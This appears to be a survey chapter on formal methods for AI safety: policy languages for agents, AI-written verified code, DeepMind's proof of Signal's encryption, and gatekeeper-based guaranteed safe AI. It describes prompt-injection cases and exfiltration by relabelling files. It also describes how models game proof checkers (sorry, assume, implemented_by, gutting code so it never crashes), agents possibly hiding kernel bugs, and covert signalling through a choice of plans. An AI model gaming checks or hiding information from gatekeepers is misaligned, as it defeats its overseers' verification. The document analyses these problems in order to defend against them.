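When the agent is about to send a file, the program checks whether the recipient is a colleague. If not, it asks the user first. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action or ask the language model to reconsider, although reconsidering depends on the model's judgement.

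AgentSpec guarantees only that if a rule's trigger occurs and every check returns true, the enforcement happens before the action. It guarantees nothing about actions that no rule mentions. Users have to trust the code that intercepts the agent's actions and the small Python functions behind checks such as `is_to_colleague`.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot. With the rules on, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. When a code-writing agent was given risky instructions, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run. Another 58 were in two categories where the code did not contain the flaw in question. Wang and colleagues reviewed the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. Checking the rules took a few milliseconds, while the agents ran for 10 to 25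 seconds. But Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from the benchmark's descriptions of each risk, so the results do not show how well rules work against unforeseen risks.

Later languages can express more kinds of policy. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes permitted sequences of tool calls and can compare values across steps, for example to require that a payment go to an account returned by an earlier call. *AgentCap* (2026) records where each argument came from, so a policy can allow a payment the user requested but reject a recipient named in a document. FORGE, the language in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), handles chains of events of any length, including chains that pass through several agents.

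Some of these systems also rely on a language model for part of the check. Sapien can pass plain-English conditions to a model that classifies the call. *VeriGuard* (2025) proves its policy code correct, but a language model extracts the values the code receives. If the model extracts the wrong recipient, the proof still holds but the system makes the wrong decision.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) combines a policy language with information-flow labels for agents that type commands into a terminal. Because the text of a command might not reveal what it does, Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records which files it reads and writes, and holds back its network requests. It keeps the changes and releases the requests only if the policy allows everything the command did.

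If an agent may upload a status report but not the company's inventory, Tether allows it to upload the report. If the agent then copies the inventory over the report and tries the same upload again, Tether blocks the second upload because the copy gave the report the inventory's label. When a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data flowed from the first to the second. This over-approximation avoids missed flows but sometimes blocks harmless work.

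Tether's policies are written in Lean, so policy writers can prove properties of a policy, for example that it never allows network access after the agent reads a sensitive file. Such a proof covers only the policy's model of the agent's actions. Users also have to trust the operating system, the code that works out what each command did, Lean's compiler, and Lean's runtime, where the lean-zip tests found a memory overflow.

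On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope, which excludes attacks that involve systems it cannot trace, such as databases, and attacks that break no rule about data flow. It wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. These rates are much lower than the losses in the Slack tests, but coding tasks probably depend less on sending out what the agent has just read.

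### Who writes the policy

All three mechanisms enforce a policy that somebody has to write, and the right policy depends on the user. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request to send 100 dollars to Bob. Asking the user to confirm is a nuisance if Bob is the user's son, but it may prevent a mistake if the user also has a colleague called Bob.

Language models can write rules, with mixed results. OpenAI's o1 wrote AgentSpec rules that caught 87% of risky programs in new test cases. Some rules covered only the sensitive files listed in the examples. Another rule, meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids, banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. A person can review such rules before use, but has to notice what they leave out as well as what they forbid.

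A strict policy also needs exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents may have good reason to follow outside instructions, such as a software library's documentation, and suggests asking a person to approve such cases. Costa et al. and Odersky et al. both warn that people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading them. Formal rules can reduce the number of requests by letting provably permitted actions proceed without approval.

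### Harm from permitted actions

A policy restricts actions and data flows, but the same permitted action can be helpful or harmful. For example, the policy lets the mail assistant send a summary to the manager but does not require the summary to be accurate. Odersky and colleagues state that TACIT does not address wrong results. Sistla and colleagues argue that no formal guardrail can stop attacks that use permitted actions without also blocking useful work. Preventing these attacks would require a specification of what the user wants from the task.

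These guarantees also do not cover text shown to a person. In one of TACIT's AgentDojo tests, a user asked the agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted recommendation, in its answer. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack, but Odersky and colleagues argue that the type system worked as intended because the policy allows public reviews to reach the user. Costa and colleagues likewise treat replies to the user as having no consequences by default, although FIDES can check them too. A user who trusts the reply might still book the other hotel, and no type checker or tool-call rule applies to that decision.

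## AI systems that write programs together with proofs

The mechanisms in the previous section limit what an agent's code may do, but they do not ensure that the code computes the right result. A proof can ensure this too, provided someone has defined the right result. In vericoding, a language model receives a formal specification and produces a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets it. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) contrasts this with "vibe coding", in which a model writes possibly faulty code from a description in ordinary language.

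### An untrusted writer and a checker

The model does not have to be reliable, because a separate checker accepts or rejects each program and proof it proposes, as with a network that learns a barrier function. After a rejection, the model receives the error messages and tries again. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers proofs one of the best applications of language models because the checker rejects any invented step and the model only has to try again.

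Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny program finds the largest number in an array:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
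    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The specification is at the top. The precondition, after `requires`, is that the array is not empty. The postconditions, after `ensures`, are that no number in the array is larger than m and that m is one of the numbers. In a vericoding task, the model receives these lines and writes everything between the outer braces.

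Dafny cannot try every array, so it relies on loop invariants, which are conditions that hold every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here they are that i stays within the array's length, that m is at least as large as each of the first i numbers, and that m is one of them. For the array 3, 7, 5, the loop starts with i = 1 and m = 3, and it ends with i = 3 and m = 7. Dafny has to prove three things:

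- The invariants hold when the loop starts.
- If they hold before one pass through the loop, they also hold after it.
- When the loop ends, i equals the length of the array, so the invariants imply the postconditions.

This is a proof by induction, like the one for barrier functions. Dafny passes each step to an SMT solver. If the model leaves out the last invariant, the solver can no longer show that m is one of the numbers, so Dafny rejects the program even though it is correct. The Dafny paper *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) calls such annotations a barrier for most software developers, who have never studied the logic behind them, and presents a tool that uses language models to add them.

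Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, also relies on an SMT solver. In Lean, the model usually has to construct much more of the proof itself, which is harder. But a Lean user has to trust only the kernel, whereas a Dafny user has to trust the solver and the code that translates programs into logic, both of which are large.

### What a proof costs

Before language models, proofs about whole programs took years. CompCert, the verified C compiler, took about six person-years, and its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to the Dafny paper. The seL4 microkernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify (Lim, Tu and colleagues, *Pre-QED*, 2026). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts seL4 at 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, so verification took about half a working day per line of C.

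DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested the value of such proofs in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned helicopter on top of seL4. Professional attackers who already controlled one part of that software could not reach the flight controls from there. Few other projects could justify the cost of such proofs.

Coding agents have considerably reduced the work of formal verification. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that makes sure programs use references to data safely. According to the Lean project, the result is 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but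 Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies. The reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports a larger effort, in which agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code in 125,000 lines of proof. The estimated cost was a few dollars per line of Rust. This is far less than half a day of an expert's time costs, although cryptographic routines and operating-system kernels pose different problems. The agents' proofs were more verbose than a person's would be.

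*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The agents had a finished proof to work from, so the six weeks are not comparable with the six person-years the original took.

Proofs that take less effort to produce are not necessarily shorter. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a just-in-time compiler verified down to its machine code, with 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C. That is about 75 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4, though the SafeJIT figure includes separate proofs for two types of processor. An earlier version of the compiler, with fewer optimisations, needed 45 lines of proof per line of code.

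### Benchmarks of single functions

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They took these from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and used language models to translate many from one language to another. After quality checks, 10,868 remained for the experiments.

One task is to add two numbers stored as lists of binary digits, with the least significant digit first. The specification defines which number a list represents and requires the output to represent the sum. For the inputs [1, 1] (3) and [1] (1), a correct output is [0, 0, 1] (4). The model has to write the addition function and prove that it works for lists of any length. For most tasks, the model had five attempts and received error messages between them.

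These results do not compare the languages fairly, because the tasks differ. Of the 6,368 usable Lean tasks, 4,006 come from a set with no Dafny or Verus version, and some of these require several functions that work together. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues) removed this problem by specifying the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages.

| Benchmark | Models | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
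| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bursuc and colleagues, different tasks in each language | Several general-purpose models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Zhao and colleagues, the same 77 tasks | Gemini-3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

The order of the languages is the same in both rows, so Lean really was harder for these models. In Dafny, repeated repairs based on error messages tripled Gemini-3 Flash's success rate. In Verus and Lean, models kept making syntax and semantic errors before they could work on the logic of the algorithm.

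Bursuc and colleagues also found that adding a description in ordinary language did not significantly improve the results. The success rate on the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

Lean's disadvantage has since shrunk. EasyProver, the system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), resolved all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean. The test may not have been the same, since the paper compares EasyProver with proof-generation systems, which start from a finished program. The paper also does not compare EasyProver with the same language model using Lean directly, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the model.

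On another benchmark of 600 tasks, EasyProver proved 588 statements and refuted nine, meaning it produced machine-checked proofs that those nine were false. A refutation can be as useful as a proof because it shows that the program, the specification or the translation into Lean contains an error.

### Whole repositories

Real programs consist of many functions in many files, and a proof about one function often depends on facts about others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) is a benchmark of 43 Lean projects from real software repositories, including smart contracts, distributed systems and widely used Python libraries. The projects contain 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. An agent solves a project only if it proves every specification, since a single unproved one could hide a bug.

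The best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects. Every agent failed on the same ten projects, even when Ye and colleagues supplied a working implementation and asked only for the proofs. In the hardest projects, the best agent proved none of the specifications.

The agents usually tried to prove each specification separately. For large projects, people instead build a library of lemmas, intermediate results that many proofs can share. The agents did better on some projects when they wrote the implementation themselves, because they could replace a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. In harder projects, their rewrites broke existing proofs or stopped other files from compiling.

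### Signal's encryption code

Google DeepMind presented a much larger proof on 10 November 2026. Its system, AlphaProof Code, took four weeks to verify the core cryptographic code of Signal, a messaging app whose protocol WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. The proof concerns libsignal, Signal's own implementation of the protocol, after compilation for AArch64 processors, so unlike most proofs about neural networks, it does not depend on a correct compiler.

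Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe the main steps:

1. Agents defined in Lean how the processor's instructions, registers and memory work, and how Linux runs a program.
2. Researchers and several models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications. Human experts reviewed every specification.
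3. Agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model wrote the proofs. About 1.2 million lines of Lean concern the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million lines connect it to the individual machine instructions.
4. Agents audited the result and flagged 1% of it for people to check.

The last step depends on the agents' judgement. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the agents flagged everything a person should see. The experts' review of the specifications gives some protection against omissions.

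The theorems cover message confidentiality, authentication of the two users, and protection when an attacker temporarily obtains the keys. Signal changes its keys throughout a conversation, so a stolen key should expose only a limited number of messages. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, users have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and the description of the machine.

The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. They also put two previously fixed bugs back into the code, and AlphaProof Code proved that each resulting version was insecure. This is a useful test of the specifications, because vague ones would have allowed the bugs, but two known bugs are a small sample.

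Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* lists what the proof leaves out. The proof covers conversations between two people, but not group chats, the use of one account on several devices, or some guarantees against quantum computers. The researchers assumed that certain cryptographic functions were secure without verifying their code. They also did not verify the rest of the app, so the theorems about libsignal would still be true if someone added code to the app that copied messages before encryption.

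The researchers also had a head start, because others had already verified parts of Signal. For example, Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of Signal's post-quantum code. These run automatically when engineers change the code and raise an error if a change breaks a condition the code relies on. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Signal Shot, a public project that began in April 2026, aims to verify the complete app in Lean. Google declined to reveal what its proof cost, so outsiders cannot tell whether other software projects could afford one.

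The Signal proof is far larger than anything in Vero, but experts planned the work, wrote instructions for specialised agents and intervened at important points. Vero's agents had to organise each project themselves.

### A proof of the wrong statement

The AlphaProof Code researchers spent most of their effort on specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes them as saying that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

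A checker accepts any program that meets the specification, including useless ones. Suppose someone specifies a sorting function only by requiring that its output be in order:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

This program always returns an empty list. Dafny accepts it, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times:

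```
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

Requiring only the same set of values would wrongly allow a program to turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2. Even the complete specification does not limit how long the program takes.

Weak specifications are easy to miss in realistic software. One of Vero's examples is a bank ledger with a specification that requires a newly opened account to have a balance of zero. A program could satisfy this specification alone and still delete every other account whenever someone opens a new one. Ye and colleagues therefore made sure that several interacting specifications constrain each function in the projects that began as Python code.

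Language models can also weaken a specification when they write or translate it. Bursuc and colleagues had a second model compare each translation with the original, to catch tricks such as replacing a difficult postcondition with "true". When they inspected a random sample by hand, they still found a few specifications with trivial solutions. Some had lost a condition in translation, and others were already incomplete in the human-written originals. Some of the Lean tasks therefore also have ordinary tests, which the model never sees and which run after the proof succeeds. A test with the input 2, 1 would expose the sorting program that returns an empty list.

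To catch specifications that are too strong, Vero lets an agent submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, or that the reference program violates it. During the benchmark's construction, such proofs revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. They cannot reveal a specification that is too weak, because a weak specification is easy to satisfy.

OSS-Verify, a 2026 project by Anthropic and Theorem, starts from fuzz harnesses that programmers have already written. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash, and a harness is the short program that passes each input to a software library. OSS-Verify turns the harness into a theorem that the compiled program does not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. A Claude agent then writes a proof in Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines long. The project covered 239 harnesses from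 123 open-source libraries and found hundreds of bugs, some of which occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

Lim and colleagues object that a harness usually calls the library in only one way. Their example is a small library that opens, reads and closes a data stream. The read function should never copy more bytes than remain, but it mistakenly compares the request with the stream's total length. If a program reads a 64-byte stream 40 bytes at a time, the first read is correct, but the second copies 40 bytes when only 24 remain, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so the proof succeeds despite the bug.

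They invented this library as an illustration, so it does not show how many of the 123 real libraries contain such a bug. Their alternative is a harness whose input can encode any permitted sequence of calls, such as "open, read, read, close". Rules in linear temporal logic, the language used for shields, exclude misuse such as reading before opening. A proof about this harness would cover every program that uses the library correctly. Lim and colleagues have built such harnesses for 29 libraries but left the proofs as a challenge to others. These proofs are harder because they must cover call sequences of any length.

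In all of these cases, a person must judge whether the specification matches the intention. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, told Wired that he does not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to taking tests you wrote yourself. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* quotes him as favouring a middle ground, with people involved at important points.

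### Ways around the checker

A model that keeps trying until a tool accepts its answer may find ways to avoid the proof. Verification languages make this possible because they let people leave proofs unfinished while they work. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and the file still compiles with a warning. In Dafny and Verus, `assume` makes the verifier accept a condition without proof. If that condition is false, the verifier accepts every later claim, since anything follows from a contradiction.

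Bursuc and colleagues scan each answer for such features, and they added patterns for tricks they caught models using. Ye and colleagues use a stricter grader, which copies only the parts that the agent may edit into a fresh version of the project, so the agent cannot change the specification. The grader also checks the axioms behind each proof. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary Lean proofs need at most three standard axioms. The grader rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside a fixed list, including proofs that contain `sorry`.

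An agent can also prove one program correct and run another. Lean's `implemented_by` instruction makes the compiler replace a function with a different one, usually a faster version, without requiring a proof that the two agree. If the agent attaches a faulty replacement, the proof of the original function is still valid. Vero uses fixed rules and a language-model judge to look for such cases. The judge can make mistakes, so this protection is weaker than the axiom check.

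*Maestro* (2026) splits the work between agents, one of which writes the program but no proofs. This agent's instructions forbid axioms, code marked as unsafe and functions that might never finish. They also forbid making the program slower just to simplify the proof. The agent might not follow these instructions, so the system still needs a mechanical check.

OSS-Verify faces a related problem because its agent can repair the library when it finds a bug. The easiest repair is to remove functionality, since a decompression program that stops immediately never crashes. The project therefore penalises changes to the library, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and logs all changes for auditing.

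### Trust in the kernel

Nobody can realistically read proofs of this length. Reading the 6.5 million lines about Signal at 50 lines a minute would take more than 2,100 hours, over a year of full-time work. Trust in the result therefore depends on the specifications, the model of the machine and Lean's kernel.

A finished Lean proof is an expression in a formal language, and its type is the statement it proves. The kernel computes this type and compares it with the theorem. Agents and automated proof tools can construct the expression by any method, because an error makes the comparison fail.

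A bug in the kernel is more serious than a bug elsewhere in the proof assistant. With a flaw like the one from July 2026, a single false statement can be enough to "prove" that any program meets any specification. A mathematician is unlikely to run into such a flaw by accident and would probably notice an absurd result. An agent that makes thousands of attempts has more chances to find one and may have no reason to report it.

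Users can reduce this risk by running several of Lean's kernels, which exist in C++, Rust and Lean itself. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, points out that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. This works only if the kernels are independent. Two kernels could share a mistake if one programmer had copied another's reasoning, just as the two network verifiers with a common software library shared one.

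Checking a proof with more kernels cannot correct a weak specification, because every kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Users also still have to trust the machine that runs the kernels. Lim and colleagues write that users of OSS-Verify have to trust, among other things, the OCaml compiler that builds Rocq, the operating system, the hardware and the formal description of the processor.

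## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs relative to a model of the world

The proof about Signal's code holds whatever people write in their messages. But a proof that an AI system will not cause a blackout or release a virus has to cover what happens after the system acts, so it needs a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making powerful AI safe with proofs of this kind. Its 17 authors include Sanjit Seshia, who co-wrote the verified AI agenda, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

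A guaranteed safe AI system in their sense comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. It has to cover every effect that matters for safety, and should over-approximate where it can.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable and how much risk society will tolerate. Ideally, the public would help to decide this.
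- The verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in such systems. If a self-driving car completes a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But if other drivers later become more aggressive around such cars, the estimate may no longer hold. A world model has to include explicit assumptions about other drivers, which a regulator can challenge.

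In many versions of the proposal, the AI system can act only through a gatekeeper, ordinary software that carries out each of the system's plans only if a valid proof comes with it. A gatekeeper works like a shield for a learned controller, but its supporters want to apply it to much more complicated actions and to let the AI system write the proofs. If no proof arrives in time, a simpler backup system has to take over.

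### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if someone built it successfully.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A panel of human judges | Improvised tests |
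| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models by scientists | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few limited properties | Random tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logical formulas in which networks recognise some of the concepts | Automated attacks that see only inputs and outputs |
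| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Formal parts written by AI and audited by people | Automated attacks that also use internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for safety in a comprehensive sense | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Such sampling, starting where failures are most likely |
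| 8 | – | – | Sampling with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" considers a verifier at Level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. BEAVER's bounds on bad responses from language models would reach Level 9, but they do not cover the effects of the text. A single system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker model of the people around it.

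### A worked guarantee for an electricity grid

Suppose an island has a battery and a gas plant that can supply up to 80 megawatts (MW). Every hour, an AI system proposes the plant's output for the next hour. The battery covers any shortfall, and the island has a blackout if the battery runs empty. If b is the battery's charge in megawatt-hours (MWh), p the plant's output and d the demand, then

next charge = b + p − d.

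The world model consists of this equation and the assumption that demand stays within 10 MW of the forecast. It does not predict individual people's electricity use. If the forecast is 60 MW for the first hour, 80 MW for the second and at most 70 MW after that, demand can reach 70 MW, then 90 MW, then 80 MW.

The battery holds 30 MWh, and the AI system proposes an output of 45 MW to save fuel. In the worst case, this leaves 30 + 45 − 70 = 5 MWh after the first hour. Even full output in the second hour could then leave the battery 5 MWh short, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan. It would accept 50 MW, which leaves at least 10 MWh after the first hour.

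The certificate is a list of the charge needed at the start of each hour: 0, 10, 0, 0 and so on. To check it, the gatekeeper confirms for each hour that the needed charge plus 80 minus the highest demand is at least the charge needed an hour later. For the second hour, 10 + 80 − 90 = 0, which is the charge needed at the start of the third. A national grid has thousands of lines and plants, so finding a certificate would be far harder, but checking one could remain relatively easy.

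Plants also break down and forecasts sometimes fail badly. Suppose the model puts the chance of either at no more than one in a million in any hour. The guarantee is then

P(blackout within n hours, given the model) ≤ n/1,000,000,

which is 0.0024% for a day and about 0.9% for a year.

The model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to bound this risk. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. For the island, ε might cover a cyberattack that disconnects the battery. If ε is one in 100,000 per hour, the risk from model error is at most 0.024% for a day and 8.4% for a year. Adding the risk within the model, which the proof covers, gives a yearly bound of about 9%, but that risk contributes less than a tenth of the total.

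Engineers have to estimate ε because no proof supplies it, and they often rely on past experience that a new kind of AI system could make irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is inaccurate and approving the system only for limited periods. A shorter period makes the proof easier, but renewing the approval every day does not reduce the yearly risk unless someone corrects the model between renewals.

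The island's model also represents the grid as one pool of power, without individual power lines, so a plan could satisfy the specification and still overload a line.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also helped write the 2024 paper, made a stronger claim in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*, whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They reason that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible, so society should build machines that operate only with a proof of safety. In their example, terrorists use AI to design and spread a virus. The design software, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof, so the attack could fail at any stage.

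Dalrymple and colleagues accept probabilistic bounds and want a mix of safety methods, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro treat proof as indispensable. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument is valid for mathematical impossibility, because an AI system cannot make a false theorem true. But the system can look for an action that the theorem's model leaves out. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. One such weakness is that repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can change the contents of a neighbouring row.

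Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs to the hardware. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the plan, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors that have physics-based proofs and reliably reveal tampering, then combine them into larger systems. The plan requires a Level 4 world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immense.

A buyer also has to know that the delivered machine is the one the proof describes. Cryptographic signatures can tie a certificate to a particular program, and tamper-evident hardware can make substitution harder. Someone still has to inspect the hardware, so the certificate, unlike a proof in pure mathematics, does not remove the need for trust.

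Some of the proposed examples are much more modest, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials or a chip that works only in certain places. These would be useful even if the larger plan failed, and they need only a small world model.

### Models of bodies and societies

Critics mainly doubt that anyone can build the world models. One of the 2024 paper's examples is an AI system that checks whether the risk from a DNA sequence stays below a cautious limit. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are far more complicated. The measurements needed for such a simulation are also missing. Google's map of one cubic millimetre of human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes,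 and a whole brain is about a million times larger.

The framework's supporters reply that a safe model can be cautious instead of exact. To show that a virus cannot infect anyone, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it does not require simulating a body. The grid model is similarly cautious when it allows for any demand within 10 MW of the forecast.

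This answers the demand for exactness well, but it does not solve the DNA problem. The test requires a sound model of how any viral protein interacts with every protein on a cell's surface, which supporters admit is beyond current science. Ruling out cell entry also does not make every sequence safe, since some encode toxins. A synthesiser that makes only sequences on an approved list needs no such model, but then experts decide which sequences are safe, and the proof shows only that the machine makes nothing outside the list.

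With the over-cautious traffic model from the first section, however, the gatekeeper would block every plan. A useful model has to exclude some behaviour, and each exclusion can be wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general defence. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and they argue that if the world is predictable enough for such plans, people can also model it well enough to guard against them. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to cover every plan the system might propose. An AI system could also succeed by adjusting its plan as it goes, without starting from an accurate model.

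They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to check, but no more likely to be true.

### The record of formal methods

Critics who work with formal methods also cite the limits of past verification work. Engineers used formal verification on part of the Perseverance Mars rover's landing system, but they proved properties of its digital design, not that the rover would land safely. The proofs in the competition for control loops likewise cover only small models and short periods.

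The weights of a large network are also too complicated to reason about. Supporters agree, but reply that the framework does not require reasoning about them. On the island, the gatekeeper checks a number between 0 and 80 without analysing the network that produced it. This answers the objection for outputs that a short formula can check.

Critics also object that advocates cite well-understood, closed settings to argue that the method is feasible, but advanced AI in general to argue that it is necessary. Supporters largely accept this criticism. They now recommend the approach for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains, and say that it cannot remove all risk from AI. They also limit it to AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physics. The 2024 paper gives more ambitious examples, including household robots that never harm anyone, a medical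 adviser that relies on a model of the human body, and the stabilisation of the climate.

Run-time monitoring is useful because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, although critics have argued that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But detecting a failure helps only if the backup system can still recover. On the island, a monitor that detects the loss of the battery during peak demand cannot prevent the blackout.

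Supporters expect AI to reduce the human work required. AI systems could write world models as readable programs, search for gaps in specifications and produce the proofs, while people audit the models. Results since 2024 support this for proofs about code, where agents now complete work that used to take experts years. There is much less evidence for models of the physical world. Proof checkers immediately reject invalid proofs, but they cannot detect whether a model leaves out the overloaded line. Critics therefore fear that AI will already be dangerous by the time it is good enough at modelling.

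### Harm to human psychology

The proposal is partly meant for AI systems that are no longer safe to talk to because they can understand and exploit human psychology. Commentators have asked how anyone could specify that a system must not exploit people in this way, or build a cautious model of a human mind. Demand on a power grid is predictable because the choices of many people average out, but a conversation depends on how one person reacts, and a model that allows for every possible reaction also allows for harmful ones.

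Supporters respond by restricting what the system may send. Suppose the island's AI system plans 24 hours at once, and each hour has ten acceptable outputs. The system can then choose among 10²⁴ acceptable plans, and its choice can carry about 80 bits, enough for a hidden message of ten characters. If the gatekeeper also requires a proof that the plan is the only correct answer, for example the cheapest safe plan under a fixed rule for ties, the system can only submit that plan or refuse. Each request then lets through at most one bit. Proving that a plan is the cheapest is harder than proving that it is safe, so a gatekeeper might instead allow a small choice of plans and limit the hidden information to a few bits.

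This protects an engineer who needs a number from the system, but it doesn't help someone who wants advice, teaching or conversation, because those requests rarely have a single correct answer. Supporters accept that the framework is not a promising way to make chatbots safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues also recognise this difficulty. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A specification could instead forbid advice that the AI system itself believes to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. The specification often can't be learned from human choices, because several sets of preferences can explain the same choices.

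### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing parts of the proposal in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. The programme originally had separate areas for modelling tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

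The machine-learning area was due to train AI systems to use the new tools. ARIA planned to give a single organisation £18 million for this, with applications due by 1 October 2025, but it had cancelled the grant by late November. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations. He now expected most of the necessary skills to appear in ordinary models soon, which made a dedicated team much less valuable in his view. He also thought ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

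ARIA then cancelled the second phase of applications to physical systems but let the first phase finish. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) had announced nine teams for the first phase. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, says the change was made because the programme had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this turned out to be wrong.

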